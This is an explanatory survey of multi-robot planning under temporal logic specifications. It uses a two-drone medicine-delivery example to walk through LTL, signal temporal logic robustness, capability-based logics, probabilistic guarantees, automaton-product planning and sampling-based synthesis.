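# Multi-agent planning under temporal logic specifications in uncertain environments

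## The planning problem and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent planning under temporal logic specifications is the problem of choosing actions for a team of robots so that the team's behaviour over time satisfies a logical formula, called the specification. The specification states what must happen, in what order, and what must never happen. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a specification language in 1977, and it proved especially useful for concurrent programs, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. Like software that never stops running, robots often have to meet ongoing requirements, such as repeating a patrol or responding to every request. A planner that accepts only a start and a goal cannot express these requirements. The environment is uncertain when the planner cannot predict an action's outcome with certainty,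 or lacks some fact about the world that the task depends on.

### Two drones and six regions

As an example, two drones carry medicine across a town. Their map has six regions: a depot, a pharmacy, a clinic, a charger, a corridor between tall buildings, and a no-fly zone that borders the corridor. From the pharmacy, a drone can reach the clinic in two moves through the corridor, or in three by a sheltered detour back through the depot and the charger. The corridor has room for only one drone, and the wind there can push a drone into the no-fly zone.

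A *state* is what the planner's model records about the situation at one moment. For a single drone, this might be just its region, though a more detailed model would add the battery charge. An *action* is something the drone can choose to do in that state, such as flying to a neighbouring region or waiting. Each state has a *label*, the set of task-relevant facts that hold there. These facts are atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements that do not break down into simpler ones. "Drone 1 is at the clinic or the charger" is not atomic because it combines "drone 1 is at the clinic" and "drone 1 is at the charger", which are.

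As a drone flies, its labels form a *trace*, such as {depot₁}, {pharmacy₁}, {corridor₁}, {clinic₁}, where the subscript identifies the drone. Whether a flight satisfies the specification depends only on its trace, so two flights that differ only in altitude are equally correct unless someone adds a proposition about altitude. Traces are infinite in the standard theory, so a drone that lands permanently repeats its last label forever.

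The modeller chooses when to start a new entry in the trace, and this choice changes the meaning of any formula that refers to "the next step". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start a new entry only when the label changes, and they mention as alternatives an entry for every map cell or for every fixed time interval. A drone that hovers at the pharmacy for ten minutes adds one entry if entries follow label changes and 600 if they are recorded every second.

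A planner can give each drone a fixed list of actions if every outcome is predictable. If a gust can leave a drone in the corridor when the list assumes it has reached the clinic, the drone needs a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action from the current state and, where needed, the history. History can matter because a drone that takes the detour passes the depot twice, first on the way to the pharmacy and later on the way to the charger, and must act differently each time. One bit of memory, recording whether the drone has been to the pharmacy, is enough to tell the two visits apart. An automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace, can keep such records for any LTL formula. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, call a policy a strategy and note that finite memory suffices for an optimal one under LTL. If the task is only to reach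 a target, an optimal policy needs no memory.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Holds at a step when | Drone sentence |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the following step | X pharmacy₁: one step from now, drone 1 is at the pharmacy |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁: drone 1 stays away from the clinic until it reaches the pharmacy |
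| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F clinic₁: drone 1 eventually reaches the clinic |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬nofly₁: drone 1 never enters the no-fly zone |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". φ U ψ holds at position i of a trace if there is a position j ≥ i where ψ holds, and φ holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates *true* U φ, and "always φ" abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. Because "until" requires ψ to hold at some point, a drone that avoids the clinic forever but never visits the pharmacy violates the formula in the table.

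Nesting the operators expresses order. F pharmacy₁ ∧ F clinic₁ requires both visits in either order, whereas F (pharmacy₁ ∧ F clinic₁) requires a visit to the clinic after one to the pharmacy. The nested formula still permits an earlier, empty-handed trip to the clinic, so the designer has to add the "until" formula from the table to exclude it. LTL also measures time only in steps, whereas signal temporal logic can express limits in minutes.

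### Safety, co-safe and liveness requirements

Requirements differ in what can be determined from a finite stretch of behaviour. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix for a formula as a finite beginning of a trace whose every continuation violates the formula. A formula is a *safety* formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. G ¬nofly₁ is a safety formula because a single step into the no-fly zone violates it, whatever happens afterwards. So is G ¬(corridor₁ ∧ corridor₂), which requires that the drones never occupy the corridor at the same time.

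A formula is *co-safe* if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning one whose every continuation also satisfies the formula. For example, F clinic₁ is co-safe because once drone 1 has touched down at the clinic, the formula holds whatever the drone does next. A formula is safe exactly when its negation is co-safe (*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, 2017).

A requirement is a *liveness* requirement if every finite execution has some continuation that satisfies it (Alpern and Schneider, *Defining Liveness*, 1985). An example is "Drone 1 returns to the charger infinitely often", or GF charger₁, which no finite flight log can prove or refute. Liveness and co-safety overlap, since F clinic₁ is both: a finite log can confirm the delivery but can never rule it out. With a deadline, as in "reach the clinic within ten steps", the requirement is both safe and co-safe, because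 a log of those ten steps is enough to confirm or refute it.

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. The "until" formula in the table has a safety part (no visit to the clinic before the pharmacy) and a liveness part (the pharmacy visit does happen). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits into a safety property and a liveness property. They also noted that the split matters in practice because the two parts need different proofs. To show that the drones never enter the no-fly zone, one looks for a set of situations that the drones start in and cannot leave, and that excludes the zone. To show that they arrive, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling until they do, such as the number of moves left.

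### Chance and the joint state

The standard model of chance in planning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the known probability of each possible next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In the small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put. For the drones, suppose that an attempt to fly from the corridor to the clinic succeeds with probability 0.90, leaves the drone in the corridor with probability 0.08, and ends in the no-fly zone with probability 0.02.

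Planning for a team requires a *joint state*, which lists the state of every member. Two drones in six regions have 6 × 6 = 36 joint states, three have 216, and ten have more than 60 million. A planner cannot avoid this growth simply by treating each drone separately, because the corridor rule depends on both drones' positions. Random events may also link the drones. A model can multiply the probabilities of separate gusts if they hit the drones independently, but it will misjudge the risk if it does the same when one storm front hits both.

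### What can be uncertain

Wind makes the *outcomes of actions* uncertain, as do currents for underwater vehicles and slippery floors for wheeled ones. The drone's current position and goal are known, but its position after the next move is not.

When the *map* is uncertain, the robot's motion may be perfectly reliable, but the robot doesn't know for sure which labels apply where. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) consider a robot that must "first go to region 1, then go to region 2" but has only a probabilistic belief about where those regions are. A delivery drone would face this problem if the clinic had moved its landing pad, and it could replan as it learned more.

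*Sensing* can fail even when the map is perfect. A drone with a poor position fix may not know whether it is in the corridor or already over the no-fly zone. Planners then often replace the state with a belief, a probability distribution over states, which can change the route. In one example from Tumova and colleagues, position measurements are accurate in light areas and noisy in dark ones, and the best trajectory takes the robot through a light area to find out where it is.

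The *behaviour of other agents*, unlike wind, requires a choice between treating them as opponents, as partners or as a source of chance. These agents can include human operators. In a case study that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe, an operator steers the camera of an unmanned aircraft, and the model lowers the probability of a good image once the operator has done a certain number of tasks. *Robot failure* removes actions altogether. If one drone loses a motor, the other may have to take over its delivery, or the team's task may become impossible. *Travel time* is uncertain in almost any real flight. This uncertainty matters more for a team than for a single robot, since a headwind can determine which drone reaches the corridor first and how long the other waits.

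*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) separates non-deterministic models, which list the possible next states without likelihoods, from stochastic models, which assign them probabilities. A designer can use either kind to model the same source of uncertainty, such as a gust in the corridor. The choice largely determines what kind of guarantee the designer can give about the plan.

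### Three kinds of guarantee

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every outcome that the stated assumptions allow. If those assumptions include a gust from the corridor into the no-fly zone, no policy that uses the corridor can guarantee G ¬nofly₁, however rare the gust, so the drone must take the detour. Tumova and colleagues point out, for ocean currents, that assuming too wide a range of disturbances may leave no feasible plan, while assuming too narrow a range may end in catastrophic failure.

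A *computed probability* is calculated from the transition probabilities of an MDP. Suppose a drone in the corridor tries again whenever the wind holds it in place. Each attempt reaches the clinic with probability 0.90, leaves the drone in place with probability 0.08, and ends in the no-fly zone with probability 0.02. The probability p that the drone reaches the clinic without first touching the no-fly zone satisfies p = 0.90 + 0.08p, so p = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. This is the *satisfaction probability* of ¬nofly₁ U clinic₁ under that policy. It is exact for this model, but wrong if the true chance of drifting into the zone is 0.05 rather than 0.02.

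A *statistical confidence* applies when the evidence is a finite sample of flights, real or simulated. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes one such technique, statistical model checking, as simulation that yields approximate answers with statistical guarantees on their accuracy. Suppose a drone makes 300 independent test flights under the same conditions and never enters the no-fly zone. If its risk were 1 percent per flight, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The operator can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent per flight. The 95 percent refers to how often this way of testing leads to a true statement, not to the drone's risk.

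All of these can be rigorous, but each applies only under its own assumptions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that, for formal methods in general, provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

### Checking a plan and computing one

*Verification* checks a given plan or policy against the specification. The result is either yes or a counterexample, such as a trace in which both drones enter the corridor at once. For an MDP without a fixed policy, verification checks that the requirement holds under every possible policy. *Synthesis* starts from the specification and returns either one policy that satisfies it or evidence that none exists.

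Robotics has been moving towards synthesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear trend towards it in probabilistic model checking, the automated analysis of models such as MDPs. They cite a real-world trial in which synthesised policies for underwater vehicles outperformed hand-designed ones. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, also found a noticeable increase in synthesis across the literature they surveyed.

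Learning from synthesis that no plan exists can be as useful as getting a plan, because it reveals conflicting requirements. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found such a conflict in Singapore's driving handbooks. One rule suggests a gap of a metre when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids crossing a solid double white line, so on a narrow road a badly parked car can make it impossible to obey both. The drones' requirements can also conflict. Suppose both drones start at the pharmacy on a windless day and must reach the clinic within two moves without ever sharing the corridor. No plan does this, because the only two-move route is through the corridor, and both drones would have to be in it at the same time. With three moves the task is easy, because one drone can wait a step or take the detour.

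## Writing a team's task as a formula

A designer writes a mission as separate clauses, one for each requirement, and joins them with "and". The drone formulas introduced so far combine into a delivery mission for drone 1:

G ¬nofly₁ ∧ G ¬nofly₂ ∧ G ¬(corridor₁ ∧ corridor₂) ∧ F clinic₁ ∧ (¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁).

The mission does not need the nested formula F (pharmacy₁ ∧ F clinic₁), because the last clause already ensures that drone 1 can reach the clinic only after the pharmacy. No clause requires drone 2 to move, so a plan that leaves it at the depot all day is correct.

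### Recurring patterns

Robot missions reuse a fairly small set of clauses. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) condenses 245 requirements from robotics papers into 22 patterns, each with a template formula. The templates could produce 1,154 of the 1,251 specifications gathered from publications and practitioners' tools. The table adapts some of these patterns, and some from Tumova and colleagues, to the drones.

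| Pattern | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | GF pharmacy₁ ∧ GF clinic₁ | Drone 1 keeps returning to both places |
| Settling | FG charger₁ | From some point on, drone 1 stays at the charger |
| Request and response | G (request → F clinic₁) | After every request, drone 1 visits the clinic |
| Ordering | (¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁) ∧ (¬pharmacy₁ U depot₁) | No clinic before the pharmacy, no pharmacy before the depot |
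| Avoidance after an event | G (storm → G ¬corridor₁) | After a storm warning, drone 1 never uses the corridor again |
| Limited use | ¬F (corridor₁ ∧ X F (corridor₁ ∧ X F corridor₁)) | Drone 1 is in the corridor in at most two entries of the trace |

Some of these formulas require less than their names suggest. The ordering formula does not require a visit to the clinic, so the designer has to add F clinic₁ to require one. In the request-and-response formula, one delivery answers every request made up to then.

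Menghi and colleagues also list a sequenced patrol, GF (pharmacy₁ ∧ F clinic₁), separately from the plain patrol, but the two hold on exactly the same traces, because if a drone returns to both places forever, every pharmacy visit has some clinic visit after it. To make the drone alternate, the designer can add another clause from Menghi and colleagues, G (clinic₁ → X (¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁)), which forbids a second clinic visit before the next pharmacy visit.

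In a team, the "next" operator can make a drone violate that clause without moving. Suppose drone 1 is unloading at the clinic while drone 2 flies from the depot to the charger. Drone 2's move adds an entry to the shared trace, and clinic₁ holds in both the old entry and the new one, so drone 1 violates the clause. The formula G (clinic₁ → (clinic₁ U (¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁))) avoids this because it lets drone 1 stay at the clinic for any number of entries. The limited-use formula has the same problem as the original clause because it counts entries instead of visits.

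### Deadlines and distances

LTL measures time only in steps and has no measure of distance. A designer can define the proposition "the drones are at least 5 m apart", but it is equally true at 5.01 m and at 50 m.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes signals, which are measured quantities such as position or battery charge as they change over time. Its basic formulas are predicates of the form μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the team's state at time t and μ is a function that turns the state into a number. For a minimum separation of 5 m, μ is the distance between the drones minus 5. Designers combine predicates with "not", "and" and an "until" that carries a time interval I. From these they derive F_I φ, which holds if φ holds at some time within I, and G_I φ, which holds if φ holds throughout I. With F≤10 for "within the next 10 minutes" and G≤20 for "throughout the next 20 minutes", one requirement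 for the drones is

G≤20 (separation ≥ 5 m) ∧ F≤10 (distance from drone 1 to the clinic ≤ 2 m).

STL also assigns every formula a number, its *robustness*, written ρ. Tumova and colleagues give the rules for computing it:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the value μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G_I φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the interval |
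| F_I φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| φ U_I ψ | for each time in the interval, the smaller of ρ(ψ) then and the lowest ρ(φ) up to then; the result is the largest of these values |

As a small case, take four samples of a flight that fall inside both time limits:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (m) | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Separation minus 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Distance to the clinic (m) | 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
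| 2 minus that distance | −8 | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |

The robustness of the "always" clause is the smallest value in its row, 1. The robustness of the "eventually" clause is the largest value in its row, 0.5. The robustness of the conjunction is the smaller of these, so the flight satisfies the whole formula with a robustness of 0.5. The calculation covers only the four samples, and the drones may have come closer than 6 m between samples.

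### What the robustness number means

A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this property soundness. A robustness of zero does not, in general, determine whether the signal satisfies the formula.

The size of the number is harder to interpret. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines a signal's robustness degree as how far the signal can be perturbed before the formula's truth value changes, and notes that the value computed by the rules above never exceeds it. This is right if each predicate measures how far the state is from the predicate's boundary. The separation predicate does not, because both drones can move. Its robustness is 1 m, but if each drone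 strays 0.6 m towards the other, the gap shrinks by 1.2 m and falls below the minimum.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) has a theorem that covers such cases. If each predicate changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, then the robustness of the whole formula also changes by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In the drone example, if each drone's position is off by less than 0.5 m, the separation changes by less than 1 m and the distance to the clinic by less than 0.5 m, so the formula still holds.

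Because the rules keep only minima and maxima, a single moment determines the result. Separations of 6, 6, 6 and 6 m also give the "always" clause a robustness of 1, although that flight was close to the limit throughout. In the conjunction, widening every separation by 10 m would still leave the value at 0.5. This effect is called masking. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (Liu, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) counts it among the main limitations of the traditional measure and proposes an "exponential" robustness that removes masking and remains sound. Clauses can also have different units. If one is in metres and another in percent of battery charge, taking the minimum compares unrelated numbers, and the designer has to rescale them.

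Robustness in space also gives no information about delays. *Time robustness* measures how far a trajectory can shift in time without changing whether it satisfies the formula, as *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains. In the example, drone 1 is within 2 m of the clinic only at sample 2. If the deadline is sample 3, the delivery can be delayed by one sample but not two.

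STL is more expressive than LTL, but Tumova and colleagues note that verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for it. For LTL, both problems are generally decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps STL's time intervals but replaces its numerical predicates with true-or-false propositions.

### Asking for abilities instead of names

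All the formulas so far name individual drones, which becomes clumsy as the team grows. With ten drones, the corridor rule needs a clause for each of the 45 pairs. A task that calls for "any two drones with a cold box" needs a list of every pair that qualifies.

Capability temporal logic (CaTL) removes the names. Its basic unit is a *task*, which Leahy, Jones and Vasile (2020), in *Fast Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Heterogeneous Teams*, define as a duration, a region label and a count for each capability. For example,

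F≤30 T, where T = (5 minutes, clinic, {cold box: 2, camera: 1}),

requires that at some time within 30 minutes, at least two drones with cold boxes and one with a camera are at the clinic and that these numbers hold for 5 minutes. One drone with both devices counts towards both numbers, so two drones may be enough. If several regions carry the label "clinic", every one of them needs the full complement at the same time.

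Leahy and colleagues measure robustness in CaTL by the number of spare robots. With three cold boxes and one camera at the clinic, the team has one spare cold box but no spare camera, so the task has a robustness of 0. The task succeeds, but it would fail if the camera drone were lost. Because the formula doesn't name individual robots, the planner can also work with just the number of suitable robots in each region, as in *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2025).

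Anonymity is a problem when it matters which robot does a task. *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents* (2024) points out that CaTL cannot require the robot that took an ultraviolet measurement to take a thermal image too. By the same reasoning, it cannot require the same drone to visit the pharmacy and then the clinic. *An Iterative Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Route Planning with Resource Transportation Uncertainty* (Cardona, Liang and Vasile, 2025) uses a version of CaTL whose tasks can also require goods, which offers a way around this. One of its examples requires a spectrometer and 10 grams of mineral at every headquarters for an hour. A medical task could likewise require a quantity of medicine at the clinic, whichever drone brought it.

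CaTL also lacks negation, and its counts are all of the form "at least", so it cannot express "at most one drone in the corridor". Liu and colleagues' extension, CaTL+, can express both this rule and the delivery by a single drone. In the notation of *CatlNet* (2022), a CaTL+ task is a triple ⟨φ, c, m⟩ that holds if at least m robots with capability c each satisfy the STL formula φ. The corridor rule becomes G ¬⟨in the corridor, flying, 2⟩. The delivery becomes ⟨F (pharmacy ∧ F clinic), cold box, 1⟩, and one drone has to visit both places because φ applies to a single trajectory.

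According to *Capability Augmentation for Heterogeneous Dynamic Teaming with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024), CaTL+ can send several robots to places labeled "water" but has no direct way to make them meet at the same one. The designer could work around this by giving each place its own label and listing the places as alternatives in the formula.

### Requirements on connections

Some team requirements concern relations between robots, such as who can reach whom by radio. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces spatio-temporal logic with graph operators (STL-GO), which represents each kind of relation as a graph whose nodes are the robots. One graph may represent radio links, another what the cameras can see, and another distances. The graphs can change over time, and their edges can have a direction and a weight.

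The operators "In" and "Out" count a robot's neighbours along incoming or outgoing edges. The formula sets a range for the edge weights, a property that the neighbours must have, and a range for their number. In a simplified notation,

1.G≤30 Out(distance graph, weight ≤ 200 m, at least 1) (battery ≥ 50%)

requires that for the next 30 minutes, drone 1 always has another drone within 200 m whose battery is at least half full. The prefix "1." applies the formula to drone 1, and other prefixes apply it to every drone or to at least one.

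A formula can cover several graphs at once, such as one for communication and one for sensing. "For every graph, at least one neighbour" then allows the neighbour to differ between graphs. It holds, for example, if drone 1 can communicate only with drone 2 and sense only drone 3. Zhao and colleagues use this form for "can both sense and communicate with another drone". It works in their simulation because drones there can sense each other only if they can also communicate.

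The same simulation illustrates how much stricter a requirement becomes when it covers every team member. With 50 drones on surveillance flights, one drone kept at least 0.3 miles from all the others in 59 of 81 two-minute windows, but the whole fleet did so in none of them.

Zhao and colleagues check completed flights. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) computes plans from such formulas. In its search-and-rescue example, once a drone detects an emergency, a "locator" drone must assign a rescuer to it within a set time.

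### One formula for the team or one for each robot

A *global specification* is one formula for the whole team, while *local specifications* give each robot its own formula. Local formulas can always be joined into a global one, but a global formula cannot always be split into local ones. For example, suppose the two drones had local formulas that together meant exactly "never both in the corridor". These formulas would have to allow drone 1 to cross at step 2 while drone 2 waits, and also drone 2 to cross at step 2 while drone 1 waits. Since each formula depends only on its own drone's trace, they would then also allow both drones to cross at step 2, which breaks the rule.

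Stricter local rules can still enforce the global rule. If drone 1 may use the corridor only in even minutes and drone 2 only in odd minutes, they never meet there, but a drone may have to wait outside an empty corridor. Similarly, assigning the delivery in F clinic₁ ∨ F clinic₂ ("one of the drones delivers") to drone 1 makes it a local task but rules out sending drone 2 if drone 1 fails.

Local formulas let each robot or small group plan for itself. They also limit how much one robot's failure affects the others. If drone 2 loses a motor, the joint formula may be false, but drone 1 can still satisfy its local formula.

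Leahy and colleagues automatically split a global CaTL formula among subteams that plan separately. If two subteams must be in place at the same moment sometime within 30 minutes, they cannot agree on the moment, so the method requires each to be in place for the entire 30 minutes. Any plan that meets the stricter formula also meets the original, but the method may find no plan for some missions that the full team could have completed.

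The robots may also disturb each other physically. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) studies teams in which each group has a contract to satisfy its members' formulas as long as its neighbours behave as it assumes. Such contracts can be circular. Suppose drone 1 must hold its height as long as drone 2's downwash stays weak, and drone 2 must do the same as long as drone 1's downwash stays weak. If both drones lurch at once, both lose height, but neither has broken its contract, because each drone's assumption about the other was violated.

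Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when contracts of this kind together guarantee the global specification. Every robot that satisfies its own formula must also behave as its neighbours assume, and there must be no cycle of groups in which each can break the next one's assumption. Smaller groups reduce the computation, but each group must then treat more outside influence as a disturbance and so plan more cautiously.

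### Putting uncertainty into the formula

Formulas of the kinds above are either true or false of a single execution. Paul and colleagues assume that the drones and their surroundings behave predictably, but acknowledge that in a random environment a plan can only be guaranteed to satisfy its formula with high probability. A designer who wants to specify that probability has to include it in the requirement.

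A *probability threshold* can apply to the whole mission. P≥0.95 (¬nofly₁ U clinic₁) requires a probability of at least 0.95 that drone 1 reaches the clinic without first touching the no-fly zone. A drone that starts in the corridor and keeps trying has a probability of about 0.978, which meets this threshold but not one of 0.98. Formulas of this form belong to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Because PCTL describes the tree of possible executions from a state, it also allows one threshold inside another. P≥0.9 (F (charger₁ ∧ P≥0.95 (¬nofly₁ U clinic₁))) requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the drone reaches the charger in a state that satisfies the first formula.

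A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a single predicate fails, as in G≤20 (P(separation ≥ 5 m) ≥ 0.95). Suppose the forecast separation at some moment is normally distributed with a mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The probability that the separation is at least 5 m is then about 0.977, so the constraint holds at that moment. With a normal distribution, the constraint is equivalent to an ordinary STL predicate with a safety margin, which requires the mean to exceed 5 m by at least 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.82 m here.

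This constraint applies to each moment separately, so the probability of keeping the distance throughout can be much lower than 0.95. Over four samples, it could be as low as 0.80 if the failures never coincide. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related would have to require 0.9875 at each sample to guarantee 0.95 over all four.

A chance constraint also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. *Risk measures* do. Tumova and colleagues cite a version of STL, proposed by Safaoui and colleagues in 2020, that places risk constraints on the predicates. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages over the worst outcomes. A designer could use it to require that the average separation in the worst 5 percent of cases be at least 5 m.

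Suppose the separation is 6 m with probability 0.96 and 4.9 m otherwise. The worst 5 percent of cases are then the 4 percent at 4.9 m and another 1 percent at 6 m. Their average is 5.12 m, so the requirement holds. If the drones collide in those 4 percent of cases instead, the average falls to 1.2 m and the requirement fails. Both situations satisfy the chance constraint P(separation ≥ 5 m) ≥ 0.95, because the probability of a breach is 4 percent in each.

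## Computing a joint plan when the map is known

If the planner knows the map and every move succeeds, planning is a search for moves whose trace satisfies the formula. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns satisfies the formula, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The standard method for LTL is both, but the computation it requires grows so steeply with team size that much of the research on teams tries to avoid that growth.

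### From a formula to a plan in four steps

The method begins by translating the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, which has a finite set of states, one initial and some accepting, and rules that give the possible next states for each label. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run over the trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Tumova and colleagues note that an algorithm can translate any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller than that.

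For "pick up, then deliver", or F clinic₁ ∧ (¬clinic₁ U pharmacy₁), four states are enough:

| State | Next state on pharmacy₁ | Next state on clinic₁ | Next state on any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (initial) | Carrying | Failed | Empty |
| Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Carrying |
| Delivered (accepting) | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Adding the clause G ¬nofly₁ requires no new state, only a rule that nofly₁ leads from every state to "failed".

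The second step combines the automaton with the drone's possible movements into a *product*. Each product state pairs a region with an automaton state, so one drone has 6 × 4 = 24 of them. A transition between two product states requires that the drone can fly from one region to the other, and that the automaton makes the matching transition on the label of the region the drone leaves. One plan runs through the product like this:

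| Region | Automaton state on arrival | Automaton state after reading the label |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Empty | Empty |
| Pharmacy | Empty | Carrying |
| Corridor | Carrying | Carrying |
| Clinic | Carrying | Delivered |
| Clinic (waiting) | Delivered | Delivered |

A drone that flies straight from the depot through the charger to the clinic ends in the "failed" state, from which it can never reach an accepting state.

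The third step searches the product for a *lasso*, a path from the initial state to an accepting state followed by a cycle back to that accepting state. Searching for lassos is enough because the product is finite. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the drone can repeat the moves between those two visits forever. If the product contains no lasso, no plan satisfies the formula.

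The last step drops the automaton states from the lasso and keeps the moves. This leaves a prefix that the drone flies once (depot, pharmacy, corridor, clinic) and a suffix that it repeats forever (wait at the clinic). For the patrol GF pharmacy₁ ∧ GF clinic₁, the suffix would be a round trip between the two places. If moves have weights, a shortest-path search finds the lasso with the lowest weight. If the environment reacts or outcomes are random, a single path is not enough, and the product generally needs a deterministic automaton, which can be far larger.

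### How the product grows

For a team, each product state pairs an automaton state with a joint state. With a four-state automaton, the 36 joint states of two drones give 144 product states. If the formula includes the corridor rule, a joint state with both drones in the corridor leads to "failed", so the search only returns plans in which one of them waits or takes the detour.

On a map of six regions, ten drones have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 joint states, and the automaton usually grows with the number of drones too. If each drone has its own delivery to make, the automaton must record whether each one is empty, carrying or finished. That takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, not counting "failed", and the product then has about 3.6 trillion states.

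Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2021) measured how this growth affects run time in *Hierarchical Multi-robot Strategies Synthesis and Optimization under Individual and Collaborative Temporal Logic*. They first pruned each robot's map to the regions with tasks. With two robots and four joint tasks, the product had 34,848 states and the method took 12 seconds. Adding a third robot raised this to 3.2 million states and nearly 12 hours, which is about 3,400 times as long for 93 times as many states. With three robots and six joint tasks, the method ran out of memory on a computer with 128 GB.

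### Sampling the product without building it

A planner needs only one lasso, and most of the product's states are not on it. *Sampling-Based Optimal Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems under Global Temporal Tasks* (Kantaros and Zavlanos, 2017) therefore grows a tree of product states from the initial one. In each round, the algorithm picks a state in the tree, draws a possible next region for each robot, and adds the resulting state if the automaton permits the move. It also reconnects older states to the new one if that lowers the total weight of their paths. Once the tree contains an accepting state, tracing the branches from that state back to the root gives the prefix. A second tree, rooted at the accepting state, gives the suffix.

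Purely random sampling rarely makes progress with a large team, so the successor algorithm, STyLuS*, biases the sampling. It first deletes automaton transitions that no team could trigger, such as one that requires a robot to be in two places at once. It then counts how many transitions each automaton state is from an accepting state. The sampling favours tree states with a low count and moves the robots along shortest paths towards the regions that trigger the next transition.

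The largest problem that Kantaros and Zavlanos (2018) report in *STyLuS* has 200 robots with 10,000 states each and an automaton of 21 states, or about 10⁸⁰¹ product states. The algorithm found a plan in about 35 minutes, after 82 rounds. They switched off the reconnecting step for speed, so the plan satisfies the formula but isn't optimal. Improving a plan can take much longer than finding one. In a problem with nine robots and nine states each, the first prefix appeared after 0.42 seconds, and 5.5 hours of further search shortened the best prefix from 415 to 315 metres.

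The number of product states is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. When Kantaros and Zavlanos no longer let the robots wait in place, the time to plan for ten robots with 100 states each rose from about 1 second to about 18, although the number of states hadn't changed. NuSMV, an ordinary model checker, needed about 3 seconds for the same problem. Kantaros and Zavlanos also warn that steering slows the search if it leads towards states that violate the formula. This would happen, for example, if the algorithm kept drawing two drones into a corridor they must not share.

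Luo and Zavlanos (2021) point out in *Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* that the 200-robot result ignores collision avoidance and requires a formula that names the robot for each task.

STyLuS* is *probabilistically complete*, which means that if a plan exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the search goes on. For any satisfying path with K states, the probability of success is at least 1 − exp(K − S/2), where S is the sum, over all rounds, of the probability that the round adds the next missing state on that path. If K is 20 and each round has a 1 percent chance of adding that state, 5,000 rounds give S = 50 and a probability of success of at least 0.993. Nobody knows these chances in advance, so a long search that finds no plan does not prove that none exists. The full product search can determine whether a plan exists if it finishes.

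### Splitting the formula into subtasks

If each of three deliveries can go to any of ten drones, there are 1,000 possible assignments. STyLuS* would need a formula that lists them all as alternatives, or a separate run for each. Luo and Zavlanos's method instead lets the planner choose the robots, and it works on the automaton alone rather than the product.

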